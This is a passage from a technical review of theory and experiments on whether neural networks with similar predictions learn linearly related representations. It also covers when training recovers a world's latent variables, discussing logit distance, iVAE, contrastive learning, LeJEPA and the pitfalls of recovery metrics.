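The result explains why networks would share a linear property, but not why any network has it. Marconato and colleagues point out that it also doesn't explain why researchers often see parallel directions when they plot the main principal components of a whole representation, including the part that the predictions don't constrain. Large distortions in that part would dominate the plot and hide the pattern, so they must usually be small. Something other than the predictions seems to limit them, possibly the choice of width, the architecture or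 the training algorithm.

### When predictions are only close

Marconato and colleagues also give two reasons why even ideal training might not produce equal predictions. First, a network with a fixed d may be unable to express the true distribution of text. Second, a softmax never gives any answer a probability of exactly zero, but some sequences never occur, so a network can only approach the true distribution, typically as its vectors grow without limit.

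Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked what happens to the theorem when predictions are close but not identical. They first measured closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which averages log[p(y | x)/p′(y | x)] over inputs x and over answers y drawn from the first network's probabilities. It is zero only if the predictions are identical. It is also the extra loss the second network would have on data generated by the first, so it is the natural measure for networks trained to predict.

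The lamp example shows that two networks can have a small divergence between their predictions and a large difference between their representations. Let network C's output vectors have length ρ instead of 2. Network D is the same except that it swaps east and north, in both the photographs and the output vectors. In D, the east photograph lies at (0, 1) and the north one at (1, 0), while west and south are unchanged. Each photograph still points toward its correct answer, so both networks give that answer the same high probability. They differ only on the unlikely answers. For the east photograph, the least likely answer is west in C and south in D.

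The divergence between C and D falls from 0.18 at ρ = 2 to 0.033 at ρ = 5 and 0.00045 at ρ = 10, but the positions of the photographs don't change. No linear map turns C's arrangement into D's, because east and west are opposite each other in C but at right angles in D. The two canonical correlations are 1 and 0 at every ρ, so their average is always 0.5.

Nielsen and colleagues prove that this works in general. They give all the output vectors the same length, permute them among the answers, and move each cluster of inputs along with its answer. As the output vectors get longer, both networks put nearly all their probability on the same answer and the divergence tends to zero. With a suitable permutation, the representations don't change and remain far from linearly related. In their numerical example, the average canonical correlation is almost zero throughout.

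| Length of output vectors | Divergence | Average canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The difference barely affects the divergence because the divergence weights each answer by its probability. The arrangement of the clusters mainly affects how a network ranks the answers to which it gives low probability, and these contribute almost nothing to the divergence. So if every input in a dataset has a single correct label, two classifiers can both get arbitrarily close to a perfect loss even though no linear map relates their representations.

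This proves that such pairs exist, but training might never find them. To see whether it does, Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. In one pair of runs, the test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the average canonical correlation was only 0.55. The classes formed clusters in both networks, but in different orders. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one network and between automobiles and horses in the other.

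The pair resembles the construction, but it is weak evidence that networks with nearly equal predictions have different representations, because these two networks' predictions were far apart. Their losses were almost equal, but the divergence between the networks was about 1.1, which is large given that guessing evenly among ten classes would give a loss of only 2.3.

The representations also had only two dimensions, which forces ten classes into something like a ring whose order can vary between runs. In nine dimensions, a linear map with a shift can undo any rearrangement of ten cluster centres in general position, so only differences within the clusters could break the linear relation. Language models lack this guarantee because they have many more tokens than dimensions.

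### Distances that control the representation

A better measure of closeness would count unlikely answers as well. Nielsen and colleagues propose the *log-likelihood variance distance*. For each answer y, let s(y) be the standard deviation, over inputs, of the first network's log-odds of y against the reference answer, and let s′(y) be the same quantity for the second network. The main part of the distance is the largest value, over the answers, of the standard deviation over inputs of

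log p(y | x)/s(y) − log p′(y | x)/s′(y)

The same calculation applies to the reference answer's log-probability. A corresponding term swaps the roles of inputs and answers, and two small terms make the result a true distance. This distance weights every answer equally, however improbable it is.

The approach works because log-odds are linear functions of the representation. If the rescaled log-odds of two networks nearly match for d independent answers, inverting the equations, as in the original proof, shows that one representation is nearly a linear function of the other. Nielsen and colleagues prove that when the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2dε (2Mε in their notation). They measure dissimilarity from 0 to 1, using the covariances between the two networks' log-odds. In the numerical example above, the new distance stays at about 1.32 while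 the divergence falls to nearly zero.

However, the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2d), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.00065 for 768. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55, so the bound was uninformative for that pair. The researchers believe that a tighter bound exists.

To study the effect of width, they also trained small networks to classify points in a plane by direction, with 20 random starts at each width from 16 to 256 neurons, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. Wider networks had more similar representations, and their predictions were closer under the new distance, which also varied less from pair to pair. This fits Roeder and colleagues' result for wider image networks, although here too the representations had only two dimensions.

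The follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler measure. The *logits* are the inner products f(x) · g(y) that go into the softmax, shifted so that they average zero over the answers. The squared *logit distance* between two networks is the average over inputs of the squared length of the difference between their logit vectors. If both networks have d dimensions, their average canonical correlation is at least

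1 − (squared logit distance)/(d · μ)

where μ is the variance of the first network's logits in the direction in which they vary least, among the d directions they use. For lamp networks C and D, the squared logit distance is 2ρ² and μ is ρ². The logit distance therefore grows with ρ while the divergence shrinks. The bound guarantees only a correlation of at least zero (the true value is 0.5), but it doesn't become misleadingly reassuring as the output vectors lengthen.

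In theory, a small divergence can also guarantee a small logit distance. If neither network gives any answer a probability below τ, the squared logit distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Even a divergence of 0.001 would allow a squared logit distance of more than 23,000. A better proof wouldn't help much, because Nielsen and colleagues show that the bound's dependence on τ is tight apart from the logarithm.

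They tested the consequences in *distillation*, which trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Some students minimised the divergence from the teacher, which is the standard method, and others minimised the logit distance, using either absolute or squared differences. The experiments used a synthetic dataset with seven classes, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and SUB (generated bird images in 33 classes). Each SUB image also has one of 33 labelled attributes, such as crest colour, and the SUB teachers learned to make these attributes linearly readable.

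| | Teacher | Student, divergence | Student, absolute logit difference | Student, squared logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, class accuracy | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Synthetic, canonical correlation with teacher | – | 0.58 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100, class accuracy | 54% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| CIFAR-100, canonical correlation with teacher | – | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| SUB, class accuracy | 91% | 93% | 92% | 92% |
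| SUB, canonical correlation with teacher | – | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SUB, attributes recovered by a linear readout | 92% | 6% | 75% | 72% |

The last row matters most for extraction. The students trained on the divergence were the most accurate at naming birds, but a linear readout recovered the birds' attributes only slightly more often than guessing would (3%). A student can therefore match its teacher's accuracy and lose almost all of the linear structure that an investigator had found in the teacher. Even with a canonical correlation of 0.99, attribute accuracy fell from 92% to 75% or less.

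These differences come partly from optimisation, not only from the weakness of the divergence as a measure. On the synthetic data and on SUB, the students trained on logits also ended with a lower divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it, so the standard students had evidently not reached the optimum of their own objective. A drawback of matching logits is that the teacher's scores for very unlikely answers may be noise. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested the method on language models.

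Independently trained language models minimise cross-entropy and have no teacher's logits to match. Minimising cross-entropy controls the divergence but, in practice, not the logit distance. If the models' last layers are still close to linearly related, the theorems on predictions don't explain why. Nielsen and colleagues note that other groups have observed such similarity under cross-entropy, and suggest that the early phase of training may be partly responsible.

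### Hidden layers

All these results concern the last hidden layer. Equal predictions alone determine much less about earlier layers. If the later layers are flexible enough, they can undo any reversible map of the activations, so two networks with identical outputs could differ at an earlier layer by any map in the loosest transformation class.

Nelson and colleagues rule out most of these maps by limiting how much the later layers can distort distances. They split a network into an encoder f, which ends at the layer of interest, and a remainder g. They assume that every optimal run produces the same final output g(f(x)). This holds, for example, for an autoencoder that minimises squared error and is flexible enough to output the average of all the images compatible with its input. They also assume that g is smooth, that it never sends two points to the same place, and that the representations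 fill a convex region. Finally, g must multiply the distance between nearby points by a factor between 1/(1 + L) and 1 + L. For any two optimal runs there is then a rigid motion h (a rotation or reflection plus a shift) such that

‖f(x) − h(f′(x))‖ ≤ c · √(2L + L²) · Δ

for almost every input x. Here Δ is the diameter of the region that the representations occupy, and c depends only on the number of dimensions.

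The proof constructs a map between the two hidden layers by running one network forward from its hidden layer to the output, then the other backward from the output to its hidden layer. Each half distorts local distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so the whole map distorts them by at most (1 + L)², and convexity extends this bound from nearby points to all points. By an existing result in geometry, a map that nearly preserves all distances is close to a rigid motion, which preserves them exactly. When L is zero, the two representations are the same up to a rigid motion.

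This conclusion is stronger than the linear one for the last layer because it also fixes distances. But the bound is very loose. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, so the permitted error is smaller than the whole region only if L is below about 0.0014, which means the later layers would have to preserve distances to within 0.14%. The constant doesn't shrink in higher dimensions. Ordinary ReLU layers can also break the assumption that no two points merge.

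The theorem may still indicate what affects agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders on handwritten digits and varied how strongly the decoder could distort distances. When the decoder distorted them less, the two learned representations differed less after being aligned by the best rigid motion.

They also apply the theorem to the hidden layers of language models, but this argument has a gap. The theorem requires an output that is the same in every run, and they use the last hidden layer, which equal predictions determine only up to an invertible linear transformation. For example, if the layer of interest is the last hidden layer, the remainder g is the identity and distorts no distances, yet no rigid motion turns network A into network C. We can close the gap by including the output vectors in g and using the centred logits as the output, since equal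 predictions determine these exactly. But the map from the hidden layer to the logits must then nearly preserve distances, which is a much stronger requirement.

Results from pretrained networks are mixed. Nelson and colleagues aligned pairs of networks that had the same training data and objective, and expressed the average error as a percentage of the representation's diameter. For two runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the error was 15.0% after the best rigid motion with an overall rescaling and 13.1% after the best linear map. They call this excellent linear alignment, but reordering the neurons alone reduced the error to 21.9%.

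For two pairs of masked autoencoders, the rigid error was 10.9% and 10.4%, while the linear error was 3.6% and 4.8%. Letting the map also stretch and shear therefore removed more than half of the error left by the rigid fit, although the theorem for hidden layers predicts a nearly rigid relation in these networks.

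## When does training recover the world's own variables?

Two networks' representations can match perfectly and still distort the world in the same way, so a proof that training recovers the actual latent variables also needs assumptions about how the data arise. In these theorems, latent variables z, such as the lamp's position, pass through an unknown process g, such as a camera, to produce the observation x = g(z). An encoder f turns x into a representation. Assuming g loses no information, the theorems describe what form the combined map h(z) = f(g(z)) can take after successful training. If h must be a rotation, the network has recovered the world's variables up to an unknown rotation, but if h can be any reversible map, the network is only guaranteed to have kept the information.

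### Why observations alone are not enough

The linear case was settled first. Factor analysis models each observation as a weighted sum of independent latent variables. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews the classical result that these latents can be identified if they are non-Gaussian, but not if they are Gaussian, because Gaussian latents can be rotated without changing the distribution of the data. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) uses non-Gaussianity to identify the latents.

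If g can be nonlinear, the ambiguity is far worse. Suppose the lamp's position follows a standard Gaussian distribution around the centre of the room, with distances in metres. Now rotate each position about the centre by 180 degrees for every metre of distance:

a(z) = R(π‖z‖) z

Here R(θ) is a rotation by the angle θ. A lamp half a metre east of the centre moves to half a metre north, a lamp one metre east moves to one metre west, and a lamp two metres east ends up where it started. Each circle around the centre rotates onto itself. Since the Gaussian is equally dense all the way round each circle, the distribution of positions stays the same, but the straight line from the centre to the east wall becomes a spiral.

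We can now build a second model of the photographs whose latent variables are the twisted positions and whose generator undoes the twist, then applies the same camera. Both models have Gaussian latents and produce exactly the same distribution of photographs, so no number of photographs could distinguish them. Yet a linear readout of the twisted coordinates recovers only about 1% of the variance in the lamp's true position.

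Another construction works for any distribution. It starts with two observed quantities, x₁ and x₂, such as the brightness of two pixels, and replaces x₂ with its percentile among photographs that have the same x₁. This percentile is evenly distributed whatever x₁ is, so it is independent of x₁. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) points out that any observed variable could therefore count as one of the world's latent variables if independence were the only requirement. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) had already shown that there are always infinitely many solutions if g is unrestricted.

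*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) turned this into an impossibility theorem for *disentanglement*, which means giving each latent variable its own coordinate. For any two or more independent latents with a density, some reversible map mixes every latent into every coordinate and leaves the distribution unchanged. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that this holds even for distributions without rotational symmetry, such as a uniform one. We can convert each uniform variable to a Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotate, and convert back. A method that uses only observations cannot distinguish the original model from the mixed one, so it cannot disentangle the latents of both.

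The theorem concerns arbitrary data and unrestricted models. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that real data may have structure that leads a model to the right solution anyway. Restricting the generator can also help. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) favours generators in which different latents change the observation in perpendicular directions. It shows that, under suitable assumptions, solutions based on the percentile construction or on rotated Gaussians violate this condition.

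### Labels and time as extra information

Most positive results instead use extra information about each observation. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to the *variational autoencoder* (VAE). A VAE trains a decoder to generate observations from latents drawn from an assumed distribution, and an encoder to infer the latents behind each observation. In the original VAE, the latents have the same distribution for every observation, which allows constructions like the twist. In the *identifiable VAE* (iVAE), their distribution depends on an auxiliary variable, such as a class label, the time, or the preceding observations. For each value of this variable, the latents must be independent of one another.

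For example, suppose the photographs come from different days, and the lamp's average position and spread change from day to day. On one day it ranges widely from east to west but hardly moves north or south. The twist would bend this narrow ellipse into a spiral, in which the two coordinates are no longer independent. A map that preserves the distribution on one day will generally change it on another.

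The proof resembles the one for linear identifiability. The iVAE assumes that on day c, the log-density of each latent zᵢ is a sum of fixed functions of zᵢ, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the day, plus terms that depend only on zᵢ or only on c. For a Gaussian the fixed functions are zᵢ and zᵢ². Now compare the log-density of the same photograph on two days. The camera's effect cancels, as the softmax's normalising sum did in the log-odds, and what remains is a weighted sum of the fixed functions plus a constant. With n latents and k functions for each, nk + 1 sufficiently different days provide enough equations to conclude that, for any two models that fit the data perfectly,

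T(z) = A T′(z′) + b

T(z) lists the fixed functions of the first model's latents, T′(z′) does the same for the second model, A is an invertible matrix and b is a constant vector. Two Gaussian latents with changing means and spreads would need five days.

How much freedom this leaves depends on what changes between days. If each latent has at least two fixed functions, or a single one that both rises and falls, such as zᵢ², then under mild smoothness conditions each learned latent is a function of exactly one true latent. The learned latents may still be in a different order, and each may be bent or stretched separately. But if the latents are Gaussian and only their means change, the matrix A can still mix them, for instance by a rotation. The iVAE can thus fix individual axes in some cases, which the theorem on equal predictions never does, but it generally doesn't fix the scale along them,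 so a learned coordinate might be the cube of the lamp's eastward position.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on simulated time series with five latents, divided into 40 segments with different distributions. They scored recovery with the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), which pairs each true latent with one learned coordinate and averages the absolute correlations. The iVAE scored above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover the latents.

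An earlier method, which trains a network to identify which segment an observation came from, did almost as well on these data. But it failed when one observed variable was enough to reveal the segment, because the network could then identify the segment without separating the latents. Khemakhem and colleagues also claimed in the published paper that the theorem covers discrete observations, but they later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim. The result therefore doesn't apply directly to text.

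### Contrastive learning on a sphere

Contrastive learning gets its extra information from pairs. For each observation x, the network sees a related observation x̃, such as a nearby video frame, along with M unrelated ones. The standard loss, *InfoNCE*, is the average of

−log [ exp(f(x) · f(x̃)/τ) / (exp(f(x) · f(x̃)/τ) + Σ exp(f(x) · f(x⁻)/τ)) ]

where the sum runs over the unrelated observations x⁻, and τ is a constant. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that minimising this loss recovers the latents up to a rotation and an overall scale in a world with the following properties:

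- The latents are spread evenly over a sphere.
- Given z, the related latent z̃ has a density proportional to exp(κ z · z̃), so it is most likely to be close to z and falls off equally in every direction.
- Different latents always produce different observations.

The encoder must also place its outputs on a sphere and be flexible enough to reach the optimum. The argument then has three steps.

1. As M grows, the loss approaches, up to a constant, the cross-entropy between the true distribution of related latents and the distribution implied by the encoder, which is proportional to exp(h(z) · h(z̃)/τ).
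2. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal, which requires h(z) · h(z̃) = τκ z · z̃ for all pairs.
3. A map that preserves all inner products up to a common factor is a rotation or reflection combined with a rescaling.

Here the endpoint that Huh and colleagues propose coincides with the world's geometry. The pointwise mutual information of two latents is κ z · z̃ plus a constant, so co-occurrences reveal the latents' relative positions. This result depends on the second assumption. If the lamp moved more readily from east to west than from north to south, east and west would co-occur more often, and a network that learned the co-occurrences would place them too close together.

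Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theory with ten latents and a random neural network as g. When all the assumptions held, a linear map from the representation recovered 99.4% of the variance in the latents, compared with 67% for a linear map from the raw observations. Recovery stayed above 98% when they replaced the uniform distribution with a Gaussian or Laplace one, or when the pairs followed a different distribution from the one the loss assumes. These scores show that the representation is close to a linear function of the latents, but not that it is close to a rotation of them, because the linear map used to measure recovery can undo any stretching.

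The theorem requires pairs that are more alike than random observations. Recovery fell sharply when the latents as a whole were more concentrated than the latents paired with a given one. If the lamp always stays within ten centimetres of the centre but is almost equally likely to be anywhere in that area by the next frame, consecutive photographs are hardly more similar than random ones, so the pairs contain little information.

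Recovering individual axes was much less robust. Zimmermann and colleagues also proved that latents in a box-shaped region can be recovered up to reordering, sign flips and rescaling if the loss matches a suitable non-Euclidean distance. In their tests, recovery worked well even with a mismatched loss, as long as the encoder's outputs were confined to a box. Without the box, the MCC fell to between 0.44 and 0.60 whenever the true or assumed distribution of pairs was Gaussian, because a Gaussian has no preferred axes.

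### Recovering a Gaussian world

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves a similar result for LeJEPA, a joint-embedding predictive architecture that trains without unrelated examples. LeJEPA pulls the embeddings of related observations together, while a penalty called SIGReg pushes the overall distribution of embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, so they can't all shrink to a single point.

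In the Gaussian world, the latents are N independent standard Gaussians, and a related observation has the latents

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a latent's values in the two observations. The idealised objective is to minimise the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² while keeping h(z) standard Gaussian. The lowest possible value is 2(1 − ρ)N, and an encoder reaches it exactly when h(z) = Qz for some orthogonal matrix Q.

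Because the constraint fixes the variance of each coordinate, minimising the distance amounts to maximising the correlation of each coordinate between the two observations. The proof works out this correlation for every possible function, using *Hermite polynomials*. These are to Gaussian variables roughly what sine waves are to periodic functions, in that they are uncorrelated with one another and add up to any function of finite variance. The first three are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. For the second, the expected value after one step is

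ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1)

so the step has shrunk it by a factor of ρ². In general, a polynomial of degree k shrinks by ρᵏ. If a coordinate has a fraction w₁ of its variance at degree 1, w₂ at degree 2 and so on, its correlation between the two observations is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

The fractions add up to 1, so the correlation is at most ρ, and it reaches ρ only if the coordinate is a linear function of the latents. The constraint on variances and covariances then forces the linear map to be orthogonal.

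The twisted coordinates satisfy the Gaussian constraint, but they are much less predictable. About 1% of their variance is linear, and the rest is at degree 3 or above. At ρ = 0.9, their correlation between observations is therefore at most 0.73, so training would favor the untwisted coordinates.

The theorem's only assumption about the camera is that it loses no information. Two networks trained on the same Gaussian world through different sensors would therefore both learn a rotation of the same latents, so their representations would be rotations of each other. The time step also takes the same form in the learned coordinates, since Qz′ = ρQz + √(1 − ρ²) Qη, and Qη is standard Gaussian noise. This result is close to what the Platonic hypothesis requires, but it holds only for an idealised world.

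### Why the latents must be Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse for worlds in which the latents are independent, their distribution doesn't change over time, and each step adds noise that doesn't depend on the current state. If every optimal encoder in such a world with uncorrelated, unit-variance outputs is linear, the latents must be Gaussian.

The proof treats each latent as diffusing continuously with density p and a constant noise level K. The most predictable features φ then satisfy

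(K p φ′)′/p = −λφ

where the primes denote derivatives and λ measures how fast the feature changes. If φ(z) = az + b, then φ′ = a, and the equation becomes aK(log p)′ = −λ(az + b). The slope of log p is therefore a straight line, which makes log p a parabola and p a Gaussian.

For non-Gaussian distributions, the most predictable feature of a single latent is a monotonic but nonlinear function of that latent, though it can be close to linear. If the lamp's position z drifts at random between walls at −1 and 1 and spends equal time everywhere, the most predictable feature is sin(πz/2), from which a linear readout still recovers 98.6% of the variance in z. The converse rules out exact linear recovery for non-Gaussian latents, but approximate recovery may still be possible.

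This is consistent with classical ICA, even though Gaussian latents are the only ones ICA cannot separate. In ICA the mixing is already linear, and the axes have to be identified from the shape of the latent distribution. LeJEPA instead uses the correlation between observations to undo a nonlinear mixing. It recovers the latents only up to a rotation, which is the same ambiguity that prevents ICA from separating Gaussian latents.

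Gaussian latents aren't sufficient either, because the theorem also depends on how they change. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a rule that flips the sign of small values at each step. This preserves the Gaussian distribution but changes which features are most predictable.

A more practical restriction is that the latents must change at similar speeds. Suppose the lamp's eastward position has a correlation of 0.99 between observations, and its northward position 0.9. The square of the eastward position then has a correlation of 0.99² ≈ 0.98, so a two-dimensional encoder constrained only to have uncorrelated outputs would do better to keep the eastward position and its square than the eastward and northward positions. The fastest latent must therefore be less than twice as fast as the slowest, where a latent with correlation ρ has speed −log ρ. In simulations that broke this condition,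 encoders replaced the fast latent with a quadratic function of the slow one. The condition would often fail in ordinary video, where the lighting may change over hours and a person's position within seconds.

### When training is only close to optimal

Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so Klindt and colleagues bound the resulting error. Let δ be the amount by which the loss exceeds the best value for a linear encoder with the same total variance, and let ε be the distance between the covariance matrix of the outputs and the identity. Then for some orthogonal matrix Q, the average of ‖h(z) − Qz‖² is at most

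D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ))

The formula for D follows from the Hermite argument. Moving one unit of variance from degree 1 to degree 2 lowers the correlation by ρ − ρ², which raises the loss by 2ρ(1 − ρ), and moving it to a higher degree raises the loss more. So if the excess loss is small, the nonlinear part must also be small. For example, if ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0, the error is at most 0.11, compared with a total variance of N.

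In this respect the Gaussian world is better behaved than classification, where two networks can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest loss without their representations being linearly related. However, computing δ requires ρ, a property of the hidden latents that an investigator would have to estimate in practice. The bound also applies only if the world is Gaussian.

### What the experiments recovered

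In simulations, Klindt and colleagues mixed up to 4,096 Gaussian latents with an invertible neural network and trained an encoder of the same type to undo the mixing. They compared SIGReg with InfoNCE and with VICReg, which controls only the variances and covariances of the outputs. The table gives R², the share of the latents' variance that a linear readout recovers.

| Latents | Raw observations | SIGReg | VICReg | InfoNCE |
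|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.781 | >0.9999 | >0.9999 | 0.951 |
| 16 | 0.734 | >0.9999 | >0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| 128 | 0.739 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.567 |
| 2,048 | 0.768 | 0.9990 | 0.9991 | 0.727 |
| 4,096 | 0.768 | 0.663 | 0.652 | 0.727 |

SIGReg and VICReg stayed above 0.999 up to 2,048 latents. Both failed at 4,096 because the batches were too small, and quadrupling the batch size brought SIGReg back to 0.9994. InfoNCE did worse than the raw observations at 64 or more latents, which the researchers attribute to a fixed setting for how quickly similarity falls off with distance. The test conditions were favourable, since the mixing left about three quarters of the variance linearly readable and the encoder had the right architecture to reverse the mixing.

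Klindt and colleagues also trained encoders on images of a simulated two-joint robot arm, where the joint angles were the latents. With Gaussian joint angles and ρ = 0.99, R² was 0.95. They then used images from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm, pairing frames a fixed interval apart.

| Frames apart | ρ, first joint | ρ, second joint | R², representation from angles | R², first joint from representation | R², second joint from representation |
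|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | −0.47 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.991 | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.981 | 0.963 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.915 | 0.863 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The arm's joint angles never explained more than half of the variance in the representation. Predicting the angles from the representation, as an investigator would want to do, worked considerably better, with an R² of up to 0.87 for the second joint. The representation contained a good deal of linearly readable information about the arm, along with much that was not a linear function of its angles.

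Klindt and colleagues present the drop as consistent with their converse, but the policy broke several assumptions. The angles were not Gaussian, the joints moved at different speeds, and angles wrap around after a full turn. The difference in speed may explain much of the pattern. At intervals of two and four frames, the second joint moved roughly three to four times as fast as the first, and the encoder lost much or all of the information about the second joint. At 16 frames the ratio was about two, and the second joint became easier to read than the first.

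The comparison still matters for anyone who trains on whatever data an agent produces. Both conditions used the same arm and camera and differed only in the choice of movements. A competent policy keeps the arm in a small part of its range, and Klindt and colleagues suggest that movements closer to a random walk would fit the theory better.

The true latents of natural photographs are unknown, so the researchers tested only whether a linear readout could recover annotated factors of variation. The readout's average accuracy was 67.7% for LeJEPA, 58.9% for DINO, another self-supervised method trained on the same photographs, and 55.5% for raw pixels. The annotated factors are therefore somewhat easier to decode from LeJEPA's representation, but this is little evidence that the representation is a rotation of the true latents.

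### Adding actions

Watching a world is not enough to learn what an agent's actions do in it. Suppose a lamp stands on an east–west track, and a robot always pushes it halfway back to the centre. The lamp otherwise stays where it is, so its next position is z + a plus noise, where z is its current position measured from the centre and a = −z/2 is the push. A lamp that ignores the robot and returns halfway by itself would produce the same data, because both rules give an expected next position of z/2. The rules differ only in what they predict would happen if the robot stopped pushing.

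Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, worked out when training can separate the two effects. Their latents are standard Gaussian, and follow the rule

zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + Baₜ + noise

The encoder again has standard Gaussian outputs, and a predictor F forecasts the next representation from the current one and the action. Two conditions guarantee that the optimum recovers both the state and the rule.

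The first condition is on R, the covariance matrix of the predictable part of the next state, Azₜ + Baₜ. The smallest eigenvalue of R must exceed the square of its largest, so that even the least predictable latent is more predictable than any nonlinear feature. When there are no actions and each latent evolves separately, this is the same requirement on relative speeds as in LeJEPA. The second condition, known as *excitation*, is that the actions must still vary in every direction once the state is fixed, which fails for the robot that always pushes the lamp halfway back.

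If both conditions hold, then h(z) = Qz for some orthogonal Q, and

F(y, a) = QAQᵀy + QBa

where y = Qz is the representation. The matrix QAQᵀ converts the learned coordinates back to the true ones, applies A, and converts the result again. It is the same rule written in rotated coordinates, as with the formulas for the circling lamp. One rotation accounts for both the state and the dynamics, so two optimal networks would share the effects of actions as well.

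Barely meeting the excitation condition is of limited use. Suppose a policy chooses actions mostly from the state and adds random exploration with variance σ². Zhang and colleagues construct predictors whose excess error is δ on the policy's own actions but δ/σ² on actions that vary freely around the same average. With σ = 0.1, the second error is 100 times the first. The construction shows that errors this large are possible, but it does not rule out larger ones.

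Their simulations with four kinds of nonlinear observation followed the same pattern. Without exploration, the networks recovered the state well and predicted accurately for the policy's own actions, but they predicted poorly for other actions. More exploration improved both the predictions for other actions and the plans based on them. The condition on the state was sufficient but not strictly necessary, since errors changed smoothly as the simulations crossed its boundary.

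The theory covers only linear dynamics, fully informative observations and the average next state, but the problem with unexplored actions does not depend on those simplifications. A network trained on a skilled agent's behaviour may contain an accurate model of what follows the agent's usual choices but no determinate model of what would follow other choices.

### How recovery scores mislead

All these experiments compare a representation with known latents, and the choice of score affects the conclusion. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested the common scores on artificial representations whose relation to the latents was chosen in advance, so any error in the scores came from the metrics.

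R² measures only how well a linear readout works. It cannot distinguish a representation that gives each latent its own coordinate from one that mixes them all, or a rotation from a stretch. Networks A, B and C from the lamp example would all score 1. An R² of 0.999 therefore supports linear identifiability, but a claim of recovery up to rotation needs a further check, such as measuring the error left after the best orthogonal fit.

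MCC is meant to test whether each latent has its own coordinate, but mixed representations can also score highly when the latents are correlated. Rotating two latents by 30 degrees gives an MCC of 0.87 if they are uncorrelated, but 0.96 if their correlation is 0.95, because each coordinate then resembles both latents. Joshi and colleagues prove that the score approaches 1 as the correlation approaches 1. They also show that MCC can miss lost information. When they kept only one of ten latents, MCC stayed at 1 because it counted only matched pairs, while R² fell to about 0.1, correctly reflecting the loss.

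Even a random representation can score well, with an MCC of 0.83 in one test that had half as many coordinates as samples. Joshi and colleagues warn that this affects studies of language models, which often use thousands of neurons and only a few hundred inputs. But by their analysis, the score for noise grows roughly as √(2 log m/n) for m coordinates and n samples, which is only about 0.2 for 4,096 neurons and 400 inputs. Very small samples seem to be the greater danger. Scoring a random representation of the same size would show whether noise could explain a particular result.

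Scores can also be too low. A network that represents an angle by its sine and cosine loses no information, but neither coordinate alone matches the angle, and MCC fell to about 0.85 in such a test. Linear readouts can also score too low. If a joint turns through a full circle and every angle is equally likely, the best linear readout of the angle from its sine and cosine has an R² of only 0.61. Some of the low scores for the robot arm could therefore be due to this way of encoding angles.

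The last example raises the question of which variables count as the true ones. Joshi and colleagues describe a circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Two physical laws connect them, so only two can vary independently. A network that tracks only temperature and current therefore has the same information as one that tracks all four, and we can't tell from the representation alone which description is appropriate. The lamp's position can likewise be described by east and north coordinates or by distance and bearing. If the position is Gaussian, then under the LeJEPA theorem training recovers the east and north coordinates up to rotation, because they are independent Gaussians and distance and bearing are not. The world's latent variables, as the theorems define them, are the variables that satisfy the theorems' assumptions, and these may not be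 the ones an investigator wants to read.

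## Can the remaining rotation be removed by finding preferred axes?

The strongest recovery theorems still leave an unknown rotation, so an investigator examining an unfamiliar network doesn't know which direction represents "east". If some directions were distinctive enough for a fixed procedure to find them in every network, two networks would differ only by a signed permutation. There would then be a finite list of possibilities instead of the rotation's many continuous parameters.

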